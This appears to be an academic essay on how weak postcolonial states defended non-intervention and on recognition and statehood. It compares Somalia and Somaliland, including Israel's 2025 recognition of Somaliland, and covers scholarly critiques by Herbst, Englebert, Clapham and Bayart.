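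Since 1945 governments have been much less willing to recognise conquest. They refused to accept Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, and a military coalition reversed it within months. Most Western governments never accepted the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, which helped the three countries resume their old statehood in 1991 instead of applying as new states. By then their people had lived under Soviet rule for nearly half a century.

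## How weak states defended non-intervention together

Most former colonies, unlike the Baltic states, could not count on powerful Western governments to uphold their statehood, so they tried to protect themselves as a group. Between 1955 and 1970 they wrote a ban on intervention into one agreement after another, until the UN General Assembly adopted it with no votes against.

### From Bandung to Cairo

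Latin American governments had earlier spent decades pressing the United States to promise not to intervene in their affairs. In 1948 it signed the charter of the Organization of American States, under which no state may intervene in another "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever".

In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met in Bandung, Indonesia. They included communist China and American allies such as Turkey and the Philippines, and they disagreed about the Cold War. But they all endorsed the equality of large and small nations and promised not to interfere in each other's affairs. In September 1961, 25 governments met in Belgrade and founded the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members stayed out of the military alliances led by the two superpowers.

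Thirty-two African governments founded the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) in Addis Ababa in May 1963. Article III of the *OAU Charter* (1963) affirmed sovereign equality, non-interference, respect for territorial integrity and the peaceful settlement of disputes. It also condemned political assassination and subversion by neighbours. Soldiers had killed Togo's president, Sylvanus Olympio, four months earlier, and some of his allies suspected Ghana of involvement.

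Each member had one vote, and resolutions needed votes from two-thirds of all members. The organisation had no army and no court that could make a member obey. Jackson and Rosberg described it as a club of statesmen who accepted a few rules of conduct. Leaders in a dispute usually asked the organisation's chairman or another respected president to mediate, and rarely used its official mediation commission.

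The members soon needed these rules. In January 1964 soldiers mutinied in Tanganyika, and its president, Julius Nyerere, had to ask Britain for troops. The next month the Organisation of African Unity (1964) arranged for African troops to replace the British troops, under the control of Tanganyika's government. Ethiopia and Somalia were also fighting over their border. In the Organisation of African Unity's *CM/Res. 16 (II)*, ministers asked both to negotiate with due respect for territorial integrity, which favoured Ethiopia because it already held the land.

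In July 1964 African leaders met in Cairo and pledged to respect the borders that African states had at independence. They called these borders "a tangible reality" in the Organisation of African Unity's *Border Disputes Among African States* (1964). Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbours, did not accept the pledge.

According to the Organisation of African Unity's *Resolutions Adopted by the First Ordinary Session* (1964), the leaders in Cairo also sought a UN guarantee of independence for three territories still under British rule: Basutoland (now Lesotho), Bechuanaland (now Botswana) and Swaziland (now Eswatini). South Africa had asked Britain for decades to hand them over, and the UN General Assembly had already warned that any attempt to annex them would count as aggression. South Africa never annexed any of them, but Britain had always refused to transfer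 them, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings helped.

Non-interference did not cover colonial or white minority governments. Article III also committed members to freeing the remaining dependent territories. In Cairo they agreed that every member must pay into a fund for liberation movements, and they urged nationalists in Portugal's colonies to intensify their struggle. They also passed a resolution urging the United States to end racial discrimination, so they evidently did not regard criticism as interference.

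Developing countries organised separately on economic matters. In June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, 77 of them issued a joint declaration and became known as the Group of 77, or G77. Many also belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement or followed its work. Ten governments, most of them Latin American, were observers at the movement's second conference that October, along with the secretary-general of the Organisation of African Unity (United Nations, 1964).

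### Resolutions 2131 and 2625

The Soviet Union gave these groups an opening in 1965 by asking the UN General Assembly to condemn intervention. It wanted to embarrass the United States, which was bombing North Vietnam and had landed troops in the Dominican Republic that April. Jordan's delegate welcomed the initiative. A speaker at the Assembly's *First Committee, 1402nd Meeting* (1965) said a ban on intervention would let smaller countries concentrate on development.

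Smaller states supported alternatives to the Soviet text. Nineteen Latin American governments submitted one draft, and 26 non-aligned governments backed another. After several days of negotiation, an informal group merged all three into one text with 57 sponsors.

This became Resolution 2131, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* (1965). It uses the wording of the 1948 American charter, so the United States had already accepted the main sentence for its own region. It also prohibits arming or financing rebels in another state, and using economic or political pressure to make a state give up control over its sovereign rights. At the UN General Assembly's *1408th Plenary Meeting* (1965), 109 states voted for it and none against. Britain abstained, and Portugal and South Africa did not vote.

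Many states could vote in favour without changing their behaviour. Malta's delegate refused to take part because, he said, several supporters of the text were openly violating it. The Soviet delegate denounced American interventions and assured the Assembly that socialism had no need to support revolutions from outside. Less than three years later, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist government's reforms.

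Governments also disagreed about what they had banned. Brazil had soldiers in the Dominican Republic as part of a regional force, and its delegate distinguished intervention from collective action by regional bodies. Cyprus's delegate wanted fewer exceptions and argued that the words "for any reason whatever" ruled out treaties that gave other states a right to intervene. He was worried about a 1960 treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore the island's constitutional order.

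Turkey voted for Resolution 2131, but in 1974 it invaded Cyprus, citing the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee. The General Assembly called without a dissenting vote for foreign troops to withdraw. Turkish troops are still there, but no state except Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus.

In 1965 the American delegate had called the resolution condemning interference "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The sponsors therefore sought to have the ban restated as law. On 24 October 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2625, the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations*, without a vote. In it, governments declared interference to be "in violation of international law" and added that no state should recognise territory taken by force as lawfully acquired.

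Such resolutions do not bind states by themselves. But when Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the ICJ (1986) cited both as evidence that non-intervention was customary law. It noted that in 1970 the United States had not repeated its earlier disclaimer, and found that states which intervened abroad had not claimed a new legal right to do so.

Weak states had helped create the law under which Nicaragua won. They had less success in outlawing economic pressure. Both resolutions prohibited economic coercion, but the judges held that the American trade embargo and cuts in aid did not breach the customary rule.

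### Votes, shared fears and superpower rivalry

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner explained in *Structural Conflict* (1985) why weak states put so much effort into rules. A country that exports one or two commodities suffers badly when prices fall, and a weak government can do little to limit the damage. Such countries therefore prefer institutions that allocate resources by rules and votes to markets, where wealth counts for more. Krasner distinguished the power to win under existing rules from the power to change them. Developing countries had very little of the first, but equal votes gave them some of the second.

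They owed those equal votes partly to the great powers, which designed the General Assembly in 1945. The United Nations then had 51 members, and the United States could usually rely on a majority. By the end of 1965 the UN had 117 members, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America. African governments also tried to gain seats in the smaller UN bodies. In Cairo in 1964 they urged each other to ratify amendments to the UN Charter that would enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15, and told their ambassadors to lobby other governments to do the same.

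Equal votes would have achieved little without agreement among the weak states. They mostly agreed on non-intervention because nearly all of them feared secession or foreign support for rebels. A government that excused an intervention elsewhere made one against itself easier to justify. Somalia and Morocco rejected the pledge on borders because they hoped to gain territory, which supports this explanation.

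Governments that broke ranks could expect public criticism from the others, but some did so anyway. In 1968 Tanzania, Gabon, the Ivory Coast and Zambia recognised Biafra, although the Organisation of African Unity had condemned its secession from Nigeria. No other African government recognised Biafra. Pressure from other governments may have helped to keep the number small, but Nigeria's size and its importance to its neighbours were also good reasons not to offend it.

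Superpower rivalry gave weak states more room to bargain. Both sides wanted their votes and friendship, so a government that one side had refused could approach the other. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan Dam, and the Soviet Union eventually paid for much of it. In 1964 the ministers of the Organisation of African Unity recommended non-alignment as a safeguard for African freedom. The safeguard was limited, because the same rivalry brought foreign soldiers and weapons into Angola and Ethiopia.

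These explanations treat the campaign mainly as a means of survival. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that leaders such as Nkrumah and Nyerere wanted to end domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if that power isn't used. A country can be safe from invasion and still be dominated if a few foreign buyers or lenders can ruin it. Getachew therefore treats the right to self-determination, regional federation and a new economic order as parts of one project to remake the international system.

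Her reading explains why governments included economic coercion in resolutions about intervention, which a concern for borders alone would not explain. But most presidents did not want to give up much of their power for this larger project. When Ghana proposed a union government for Africa in Cairo in 1964, the other leaders sent the plan to committees for study.

### What the votes did not win

Weak states made their largest attempt to go beyond non-intervention in 1974. Oil exporters had just raised prices roughly fourfold, and other developing countries hoped to gain similar power over the commodities they sold. On 1 May the General Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order. Developing countries wanted better commodity prices, more aid and technology, control over foreign companies, and the right to nationalise natural resources. In December the Assembly passed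 a charter of states' economic rights by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Britain and West Germany, whose money and markets the plan depended on.

Most of the plan failed. Rich countries never agreed to a large system of price supports, and in the early 1980s debt and falling commodity prices left many poor countries in need of loans. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which lent to them, gave more votes to members that contributed more. In 1982 Jackson and Rosberg thought that meeting these demands would be a revolution in international morality, but by then the negotiations had largely stalled.

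Non-intervention was an easier demand than redistribution, which required strong states to pay. It mostly required them not to act, and they wanted the same protection for themselves. The G77 kept defending the rule long after its economic programme had failed. In April 2000, a year after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation, G77 leaders at a summit in Havana rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no legal basis. Their opposition is one reason the later responsibility to protect doctrine left decisions on force to the Security Council.

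The American operation in Venezuela in January 2026 is a recent test of what protest can do. The Non-Aligned Movement's foreign ministers had criticised the American military build-up in the Caribbean in September 2025. They protested again in October, after President Donald Trump revealed that he had authorised covert operations in Venezuela, as reported in the Morning Star's *Non-Aligned Movement demands and end to US 'irresponsible behaviour' in the Caribbean* (2025).

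On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas and took President Nicolás Maduro and his wife into custody (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *Statement on the Recent Developments in Venezuela*, 2026). Two days later Uganda condemned the operation at the Security Council on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement's 121 members (China Daily, *Uganda's statement at a UN Security Council meeting on Venezuela*, 2026). The Independent (2026) reported that the movement called the attack an act of war and demanded an immediate end to hostilities. The African Union, which replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002, also condemned the attack (Bulawayo24, *Trump's military action against Venezuela condemned*, 2026).

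The protests neither prevented the operation nor brought Maduro back. The United States could veto Security Council action, and other governments were divided. According to The Wire's *World Takes Sides After US Strikes Venezuela and Captures Maduro*, some Latin American governments aligned with Washington celebrated, while Britain, Germany and the European Union were cautious. Accusations of domination are also unlikely to deter Trump, because he claims it openly. WOLA (2026), a human rights organisation that works on Latin America, reports that he said the United States was reaffirming its hegemony in the Western Hemisphere.

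The protests may still matter for the law. Under the reasoning in Nicaragua's case, a new exception to the ban on intervention can develop only if other states accept it, and the movement put its refusal on record. Venezuela also remained a state and kept its borders, as Uganda did after Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin.

Even this limited influence depended on conditions that weak states did not fully control. They needed to be numerous, to have equal votes, and to cast them in a forum that strong states valued. Krasner expected rich countries to lose interest in institutions where they kept losing votes. UNESCO lost about a quarter of its budget when the United States left at the end of 1984, complaining of the agency's politics and management.

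## Somalia and Somaliland

Somalia kept every legal protection that weak states had won through their votes, even after January 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre and nobody managed to replace him. The north-western region of Somaliland declared independence that May and built a working government, but no UN member recognised it until December 2025. A territory that governs itself without recognition in this way is called a de facto state. Somalia and Somaliland share a main language and religion, depend heavily on livestock, and had spent two decades under Barre, so they are probably the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of recognition and capacity.

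### A state with no government

After Barre fell, ministries, courts and police forces across the south stopped working. In a study of whether collapsed states still exist in law, Moscoso de la Cuba cites a count of more than fifteen warring parties during the 1990s. In 1999 the UN Secretary-General reported that no national authority provided health care or education, controlled the coast and airspace, or represented Somalis in international organisations.

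A German court held in 1996 that Somalia had ceased to exist as a state, and the legal scholar N. L. Wallace-Bruce argued that an entity without a government or any means of conducting foreign relations could hardly claim to be one. Most lawyers disagreed, and the Security Council kept calling for respect for Somalia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. *Right to Intervene in Failed States* (Woolaver, 2019) found that, with perhaps two exceptions, governments and international organisations have upheld failed states' protection from intervention.

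Somalia was thus a purer example of negative sovereignty than Zaire, where Mobutu at least had a government. But for nearly a decade nobody could exercise Somalia's rights. An American-led force landed in December 1992 to protect food deliveries with the Security Council's authorisation, but there was no government to ask for consent. UN officials also took over some of the state's ordinary work. Opinio Juris' *Somalia As The Paramount Example Of A Failed State* (2010) reports that two UN agencies still managed Somali airspace, a major route between Africa and Asia, fifteen years after the peacekeepers left.

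In 2000 a peace conference in Djibouti produced a Transitional National Government, which took up Somalia's seat at the United Nations although it controlled only a small part of the country. Its successor, formed in 2004, was not much stronger. But because it was recognized, it could, unlike the militias, lawfully invite foreign armies, as Mobutu had done in Shaba. After an Islamist movement took Mogadishu, Ethiopian troops fought on the government's side from 2006 to 2009, and African Union troops began to protect it in 2007.

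The money that came with recognition went first to whoever held office. UN investigators reported in 2012 that seven of every ten dollars the transitional government received in 2009 and 2010 never reached the treasury.

A federal government took over in 2012 and has made some progress, but the armed Islamist group al-Shabaab still holds large areas. Many young people in those areas have never lived under any other authority, according to *Somalia’s Juridical Sovereignty and the Perils of an Evolving Post–Rules-Based Order*, a commentary from the Heritage Institute, a Somali think tank.

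Recognition helped the federal government most clearly with its debts. Somalia had been in arrears since 1991 (Mohieldin and Abdullahi, 2024). Because the state had never legally ceased to exist, it still owed what Barre had borrowed, and only a recognised government could negotiate relief. In December 2023 the IMF (2023) and the World Bank approved relief worth $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion came from other governments and commercial lenders. External debt fell from 64 percent of national income in 2018 to less than 6 percent.

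Somalia met thirteen of the fourteen conditions for debt relief, and the IMF waived the other, which required a single import tariff at all ports. The federal government does not control every port it claims, which probably explains the waiver. The relief may eventually help ordinary Somalis, since it makes new loans and grants easier to get.

In June 2024 the UN General Assembly elected Somalia to the Security Council for 2025 and 2026, its first term since the early 1970s. UNSOM's *UN congratulates Somalia on Security Council seat* quotes the UN's envoy calling the election recognition of "commendable progress". But MyJoyOnline reports that Somalia stood unopposed for East Africa's seat, so its 179 votes are better evidence that other governments accepted it as an equal than that it had become much better governed.

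### How Somaliland made peace

Britain had ruled Somaliland separately from the Italian colony to the south. Somaliland became independent on 26 June 1960 and merged with the former Italian territory on 1 July. During those five days 35 countries recognised it, according to the allAfrica opinion article *Pandemonium Ensues As Somaliland Navigates Post-Recognition Waters*, though some may only have sent congratulations.

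The union went badly for the north. In 1981 exiles from the Isaaq, its largest clan, founded the Somali National Movement to fight Barre. After the rebels entered the main northern cities in 1988, his forces bombed and shelled the cities, and about half a million people fled to Ethiopia. By one estimate, barely a tenth of the buildings in Hargeisa, now Somaliland's capital, remained intact.

Not all of the movement's leaders wanted to secede. When they met clan elders in Burao in May 1991, some favoured a federation with the south, partly because they feared that a breakaway state would get no foreign help. Crowds who heard about the federation plan on the radio protested, and on 18 May the leaders declared independence. They presented this as restoring the state of 1960 within its colonial borders. This was a good argument under the African rule on inherited borders, but unlike Eritrea and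 South Sudan, Somaliland did not have the consent of the state it was leaving.

After independence, the new government fought a clan militia in 1992 for the port of Berbera, the main source of customs revenue. Elders settled the dispute by agreeing to put the port and other public facilities, including Hargeisa's airport, under government control. In 1993 they met for several months in the town of Borama, where they agreed to disarm the militias and share power among the clans. They chose Mohamed Egal, who had led the five-day state of 1960, as president. One house of parliament was reserved for elders, who still mediate disputes. Fighting broke out again in 1994, the year the government introduced its own currency, and ended only after further talks.

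Somaliland's voters approved a constitution in 2001. In 2003 a presidential candidate lost by 80 votes out of nearly half a million, and his party eventually accepted the result. Opposition candidates won the presidency in 2010 and 2024 and took office peacefully. Few recognised governments in the region can claim as much, but the lower house elected in 2005 sat until 2021, and the elders' house has never been elected by popular vote.

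### What non-recognition cost, and what it may have gained

Somaliland could not join the IMF or the World Bank or borrow from them. Its annual budget ranged from $20 million to $40 million between 1999 and 2007, for a population of perhaps 2 to 3.5 million, or about $6 to $20 per person. Trade also suffered because Saudi Arabia banned livestock from the region for most of the 2000s over fears of disease, and an unrecognized government had difficulty getting foreign buyers to accept its health certificates. Foreign banks and insurers were also wary of Somaliland's disputed legal status.

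In *Peace-Building without External Assistance* (2010), Nicholas Eubank argued that being cut off from aid also did Somaliland some good. Without money from abroad, the government depended on local merchants, who wanted peace because their livestock trade needed safe roads, wells and grazing land. No faction was rich enough to rule alone, so leaders repeatedly had to bring rivals into government. He thought the most important effect was that Somalilanders could accept a government that would run out of money if they stopped supporting it, even though they had just escaped a predatory state and were afraid of creating another.

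Eubank (2012), in *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid*, compared this to early and medieval Europe, where rulers who needed taxes had to give their subjects some say in return. On this account, Somaliland, unlike most African states, followed the European sequence, in which states built capacity before they were recognized.

The sequence of events fits Eubank's argument fairly well. The first government, with a narrow base and hardly any revenue, failed within two years, while Egal's broader one survived. But Eubank relied on published accounts rather than fieldwork, and he acknowledged that nobody can know how Somaliland would have developed with aid. Some of the bargaining also involved a smaller group than the word "taxpayers" implies. Egal relied heavily on loans from a few wealthy traders, many from his own branch of the Isaaq, who got tax breaks in return.

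Somaliland did receive aid indirectly. Donors spent an estimated $30 million to $43 million on it in 2002, at least as much as the government's whole budget, though probably less than half reached the country itself. The money went through charities and international agencies, so officials could not spend it directly, but it paid for services that the government would otherwise have had to provide or do without. Eubank's evidence therefore concerns governments that receive no aid themselves, and is of little use for judging countries that get no aid at all.

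Wider tests of his argument have given conflicting results. *Taxation, foreign aid and political governance* (Asongu, 2014) used data from 53 African countries for 1996 to 2010 and found the argument invalid for the continent as a whole. *On Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (Asongu, 2015) broadly confirmed it for the same number of countries over the same years. These studies cannot add much support to the Somaliland case, because their results depend so much on the method.

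Sarah Phillips (2020), in *When There Was No Aid*, agreed that Somaliland benefited from being left alone but doubted that its peace came from its institutions. When she interviewed Somalilanders about why the fighting had stopped, many said that the state was too weak to contain a new war and that people had to settle disputes before they spread. She concluded that the shared fear that war could easily return restrained people more than the police or courts did.

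The lack of outside involvement still matters in her account because it gave Somalilanders time and room to work out their own arrangements. *Ending War*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of the book, describes the result as a blend of Western government and local custom. By contrast, foreign governments and the United Nations sponsored more than a dozen peace conferences for the south, where faction leaders had good reason to compete for the offices and money that recognition would bring.

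The two explanations are difficult to separate, since people would also expect a government short of money to be weak. But they differ on what would happen if aid arrived. Eubank's argument implies that aid would make leaders less accountable, while Phillips's implies that peace might hold for as long as people remembered the war and thought it could return.

### Las Anod

The most serious evidence against both accounts comes from Las Anod, a city in the east. Most people there belong to the Dhulbahante clan, which never supported independence as strongly as the Isaaq did. Somaliland's army took the city in 2007 from Puntland, a self-governing neighbouring region that considers itself part of Somalia. In late December 2022, after the killing of a local politician, security forces shot at protesters. Clan elders announced in February 2023 that they wanted to be governed from Mogadishu, and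 heavy fighting began. Somaliland's forces shelled the city for months. The fighting killed more than a hundred people and drove well over 100,000 from their homes before local militias overran the army's main base in August.

Eubank's argument can explain part of this. Most of Somaliland's revenue came through Berbera, in Isaaq territory, so the government had much less reason to bargain with the Dhulbahante than with the traders who financed it. Phillips's account offers a similar explanation, because the memory of Barre's bombing was mainly held by the Isaaq. But if these explanations are right, the peace settlement covered only part of the territory Somaliland claims. In October 2023 the federal government recognised the new local administration in Las Anod, which gave the city's leaders a legal standing that Somaliland did not have.

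### How far the comparison goes

Somalia shows that a state can survive in law for years with no government, and Somaliland shows that a population can build a fairly peaceful and democratic government without recognition. Recognition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for order. It is much harder to say whether withholding recognition helps, because the two places differed in other ways. Britain had interfered less with clan authority in the north than Italy had in the south, the Isaaq were a clear majority in the north, and the Somali National Movement was the only large armed organisation there when Barre fell. The south had several rival forces and a capital worth fighting over.

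Puntland also weakens the case that non-recognition caused the difference between Somaliland and the south. It has been more stable than the south since 1998 without claiming independence, which suggests that local clan politics explains some of the difference.

The two cases also depend on each other. Other governments refused to recognise Somaliland largely because they recognised Somalia within its 1960 borders. Somaliland could survive without legal protection because Somalia had no army capable of retaking it. A stronger government in Mogadishu might have retaken Somaliland, as Nigeria retook Biafra.

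### Israel's recognition

Ethiopia was the first state to come close to recognizing Somaliland. On 1 January 2024, the landlocked country signed an agreement for access to Somaliland's coast, and Somaliland said the agreement would lead to recognition. Somalia protested, with support from Egypt and Turkey. In December 2024, Turkey brokered a deal in which Ethiopia reaffirmed Somalia's territorial integrity. The legal rule gave Somalia's allies a common position to defend, but their military support for Mogadishu probably also mattered.

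On 26 December 2025 Israel recognised Somaliland, which pledged in return to join the Abraham Accords, agreements that normalise relations between Israel and Arab or Muslim countries. According to the Atlantic Council's *After Israel’s recognition of Somaliland, what comes next?*, Israeli officials linked the decision to countering Iran and the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, across the Gulf of Aden from Somaliland. Somaliland had been a working state for decades, so its location and Israel's war with the Houthis explain the timing better than its record of government.

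The African Union's Peace and Security Council demanded that Israel revoke the decision at once, according to The Media Line's *From Hargeisa to Berbera*. The head of the African Union's Commission cited the 1964 pledge on borders. Yet an African Union fact-finding mission in 2005 had called Somaliland's claim "historically unique and self-justified", partly because the 1960 union was never ratified. Many African governments had reason to ignore that finding, since they feared encouraging secessionists at home.

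Somalia used its seat on the Security Council to get an emergency meeting on 29 December. Only Israel and the United States defended the recognition of Somaliland, allAfrica reports, and the American delegate compared it to other governments' recognition of Palestine. Three days later Somalia took over the Council's rotating presidency. Somalia's government could thus get nearly the whole Council to reject the independence of the people who governed Hargeisa, a city it had not been able to enter for 34 years.

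This opposition did not make Israel back down. Jackson and Rosberg's remark about outcasts may apply here, because many of the governments that objected were already condemning Israel over Gaza, and one more dispute with them did it relatively little further harm.

No other UN member had followed Israel in recognising Somaliland by early November 2026, when Africanews' *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026) reported the arrival of Israel's ambassador in Hargeisa. The United States defended Israel's decision but still treats Somaliland as part of Somalia. Somaliland's gains so far are modest. Israel has trained 50 water engineers and is due to help desalinate seawater at Berbera, according to JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world's first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026), and Somaliland's president hoped security cooperation would start by the end of the year. One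 of his advisers has asked for air defences against Turkey, whose military presence in Somalia is growing. Recognition may therefore draw Somaliland into a conflict in which it previously had little part.

Israel's elections in the autumn of 2026 weakened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who had signed the declaration, and his rival Gadi Eisenkot received the mandate to form a government. Somaliland's leaders worried that a new government might change course. Israeli sources assured them that the recognition was not controversial in Israeli politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't*, which cited the Israeli broadcaster KAN on 12 November. Somalia has never had to worry about a single foreign election in this way, because nearly every government recognises it.

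## Objections from Africanist and postcolonial scholars

Recognition helps explain why Somalia still exists in law, but not why self-governing Puntland never tried to leave as Somaliland did. Jackson and Rosberg said little about regions like Puntland, because they mainly explained how recognised states withstood attempts to break them up.

Several Africa specialists agree that the survival of weak states is puzzling but think recognition explains less of it than Jackson and Rosberg claimed. Postcolonial scholars, who study how colonial rule still shapes politics and ideas, have mostly objected to the category of the quasi-state itself.

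### Empty land and convenient borders

The American political scientist Jeffrey Herbst began his argument in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) with geography. Africa had plenty of land and few people. By his figures, it took sub-Saharan Africa until about 1975 to reach the population density that Europe had in 1500. A ruler who wanted to govern a distant region had to pay for roads, garrisons and officials to tax a few people, who could often move away. Precolonial rulers therefore fought over people, cattle and trade more than over land, and their authority usually faded with distance from the capital.

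The colonial powers drew firm borders around these regions but spent little on governing them, so the presidents who took over at independence inherited more land than they could control. A rule that froze the borders suited these presidents because it spared them the cost of defending remote areas and let them concentrate on the capital. Seizing a neighbour's thinly populated borderlands would have added to their costs and brought in hardly any revenue.

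If Herbst is right, recognition may have been more a result of African governments' restraint than its cause. They left each other's land alone because conquest was not worth the effort, and the legal rule mostly formalized what they would have done anyway. A powerless party that relied on recognition would then be safe only as long as it had nothing worth the effort of taking.

But the wars do not fit this explanation very well. Somalia invaded the Ogaden in 1977 even though the region is dry and thinly populated. Rwanda is one of the most crowded countries in Africa, and its army occupied a part of Congo with fertile land and valuable minerals, yet it annexed nothing. Low population density also did not stop Emperor Menelik II from roughly doubling Ethiopia's territory in the late nineteenth century. Conquest almost stopped after independence, although the region's population has grown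 about fivefold since 1960, which should have made land more worth fighting over.

Herbst's point about presidents' interests is stronger, but Jackson and Rosberg had already said something similar about the vulnerability of African governments. Herbst also evidently thought recognition had real effects, because in 1996 he proposed that other governments withdraw it from states that had stopped governing.

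### Why so few regions tried to leave

Recognition can help a government defeat secessionists, but African governments had to fight them surprisingly rarely. Englebert and Hummel (2005), in *Let's stick together*, found that over four decades Africa had fewer secessionist conflicts than most other regions, despite plenty of political violence and more of the conditions that usually accompany separatism. According to Englebert (2005), only Latin America had had fewer attempts at secession since 1960. Englebert (2009), in *Africa*, judged from patterns elsewhere that the continent should have had two to five times as much secessionist conflict as it did.

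An older explanation was that governments bought off regional leaders with jobs and money. Englebert thought this explained the 1960s and 1970s. But an economic crisis then left governments with much less to hand out, and the regions that lost most still seldom tried to leave. The political scientist William Reno had suggested that warlords kept their ties to the recognised government because foreign companies preferred to deal with a sovereign partner. This could explain the behaviour of warlords in mining areas, but not of a schoolteacher or a chief in a poor and peaceful province.

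Englebert's own explanation is legal command, his term for the power to order people around with the backing of the law, which only a recognised state can confer. A government that has run out of money can still issue decrees and appoint governors, chiefs, policemen and court clerks, who can each use their office to get money or obedience. Harvey Glickman, reviewing the book, notes that even officials unpaid for months can extort bribes. Englebert adds that arbitrary officials create work for fixers who help people deal with them, so even some of the victims gain something from the state.

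A regional leader who secedes gives all of this up for an office in a state that nobody recognises. Englebert and Hummel therefore expected leaders to support secession only if they could gain more from an unrecognised state than from a share of power in the recognised one. They argued that the advantage of holding power in a recognised state is unusually large in Africa, because its economies are poor and depend on a few commodities, which leaves few other ways to get rich, and because officials rarely have to account for how they use their powers.

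This fits Puntland and Las Anod, whose leaders gained a recognised position within Somalia after they drove out Somaliland's army. It also fits Barotseland, a former kingdom in western Zambia and one of Englebert's main cases. Its leaders negotiated an agreement on self-rule before Zambia became independent in 1964, and the government scrapped it five years later. The region had its own king and a clear grievance, but no war of secession followed.

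Englebert also used the English-speaking regions of Cameroon as an example of compliance, but separatists there declared independence in 2017, and the war that followed has killed more than 6,000 people. His theory may still explain part of what happened. The crisis began when lawyers and teachers protested against the government sending French-speaking judges and teachers into their courts and schools. Such people had held a small share of legal command and were losing it. But this explanation came after the event, so it is much weaker evidence for his theory than a successful prediction would have been.

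The low number of secessions also has other possible explanations. Many African ethnic groups are too small to form a state. Rebels in a weak state may also find it easier to capture the capital, as they did in Uganda in 1986, Chad in 1990 and Zaire in 1997, than to hold a breakaway province. The second explanation is compatible with Englebert's, since the capital is worth more if whoever holds it also gets the benefits of recognition.

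Jackson and Rosberg could accept most of this. Recognised offices are more attractive than unrecognised ones only because other governments refuse to recognise secessionists. Englebert sees his argument as building on theirs, and he mainly adds an explanation of how foreign governments' decisions affect the choices of people in a distant province. The status also looks less fragile in his account than in theirs, because many people inside the country have an interest in keeping it. A powerless party might therefore do better if its status gave many others something to lose. In the African cases, however, much of what those people stood to lose was the ability to take money from people with even less power.

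### Degrees of statehood and the uses of dependence

Christopher Clapham, a British specialist on African politics, argued in *Degrees of statehood* (1998) that Jackson's line between states and non-states is too sharp. In his view, entities meet the criteria for international statehood to varying degrees, and some that scholars habitually call states do not carry out even a state's minimal responsibilities.

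Liberia in the early 1990s is a good example. Charles Taylor's rebels held most of the country and sold timber, rubber and other goods to foreign companies. The recognised government held little more than the capital, Monrovia, and survived there only with the help of West African troops. Anyone who wanted to do business in the interior had to deal with Taylor.

Jackson could answer that he had already allowed for degrees in positive sovereignty, and that the legal distinction still mattered. Taylor evidently thought it did, because he kept fighting for the presidency even though he already controlled most of Liberia's wealth. He won the presidential election in 1997, and his government then took over the country's seat at the United Nations.

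Clapham's view still better describes how other governments and companies behave. Recognition brings a UN seat, embassies, loans, valid contracts and the right to invite foreign troops, and a government can have some of these without the others. Somalia in the 1990s was still a UN member but had nobody to sign for a loan. So a party that depends on its status could lose much of the practical benefit while formally keeping that status.

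The French political scientist Jean-François Bayart objected to the picture of African rulers as passive recipients of other people's goodwill. He used the term "extraversion" to describe how rulers draw money, weapons and prestige from an unequal relationship with outsiders and use them against rivals at home. He thought this practice was much older than independence. Coastal rulers were already doing it when they sold captives to European slave traders for guns.

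Mobutu did this with great skill. He presented himself to Western governments as a barrier against communism, and they sent him loans and the troops that rescued him in Shaba. These governments were upholding a rule in Jackson's account, whereas in Bayart's, Mobutu had given them good reasons to help him and was actively using his own weakness.

Bayart also questioned whether such states had failed. The Elcano Royal Institute's *‘Failed States’ in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of this literature, describes his idea of a "politics of the belly", in which officials feed on the state and share the proceeds with their followers. On this view, corruption is a way of spreading power and wealth, and a state that does little for its citizens may work quite well for the people who run it.

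The review's main objection is that theories of this kind treat African politics as all of one kind. They do not explain why some countries with a lot of patronage grew much faster than others, or why patronage failed to save so many rulers from coups and civil wars. The political scientist Chris Allen partly explained these differences by how rulers organised patronage. Presidents in Tanzania, Zambia and Senegal brought it under the control of a central bureaucracy, while in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia it remained a winner-takes-all contest. The countries with central control have mostly avoided state collapse, though according to the review the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

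Extraversion also explains the survival of rulers better than the survival of states. After the Cold War, Mobutu had much less to offer the West. The United States and its allies cut off most of their aid in the early 1990s, and few foreign governments tried to save him in 1997. But the state survived his fall within the same borders, before its new government had had time to make itself useful to anyone. Bayart's argument is still a warning that a powerless party with nothing to offer might keep its legal title but find nobody willing to do much to help it.

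### Was Belgium a quasi-state?

In his 1990 book, Jackson argued that quasi-states exist more through the support and indulgence of other states than through their own efforts. The political theorist Siba Grovogui replied in *Sovereignty in Africa* (2001) that this was also true of several European states, and that scholars were comparing Africa with an idealised Europe in which every state had earned its independence.

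Belgium is his best example. It broke away from the Dutch king in 1830. The following August a Dutch army defeated the Belgian forces within ten days, and only the arrival of French troops saved the new state. The great powers then negotiated a settlement, and in 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. This closely resembles the rescue of Zaire in Shaba, but political scientists do not usually call Belgium a quasi-state.

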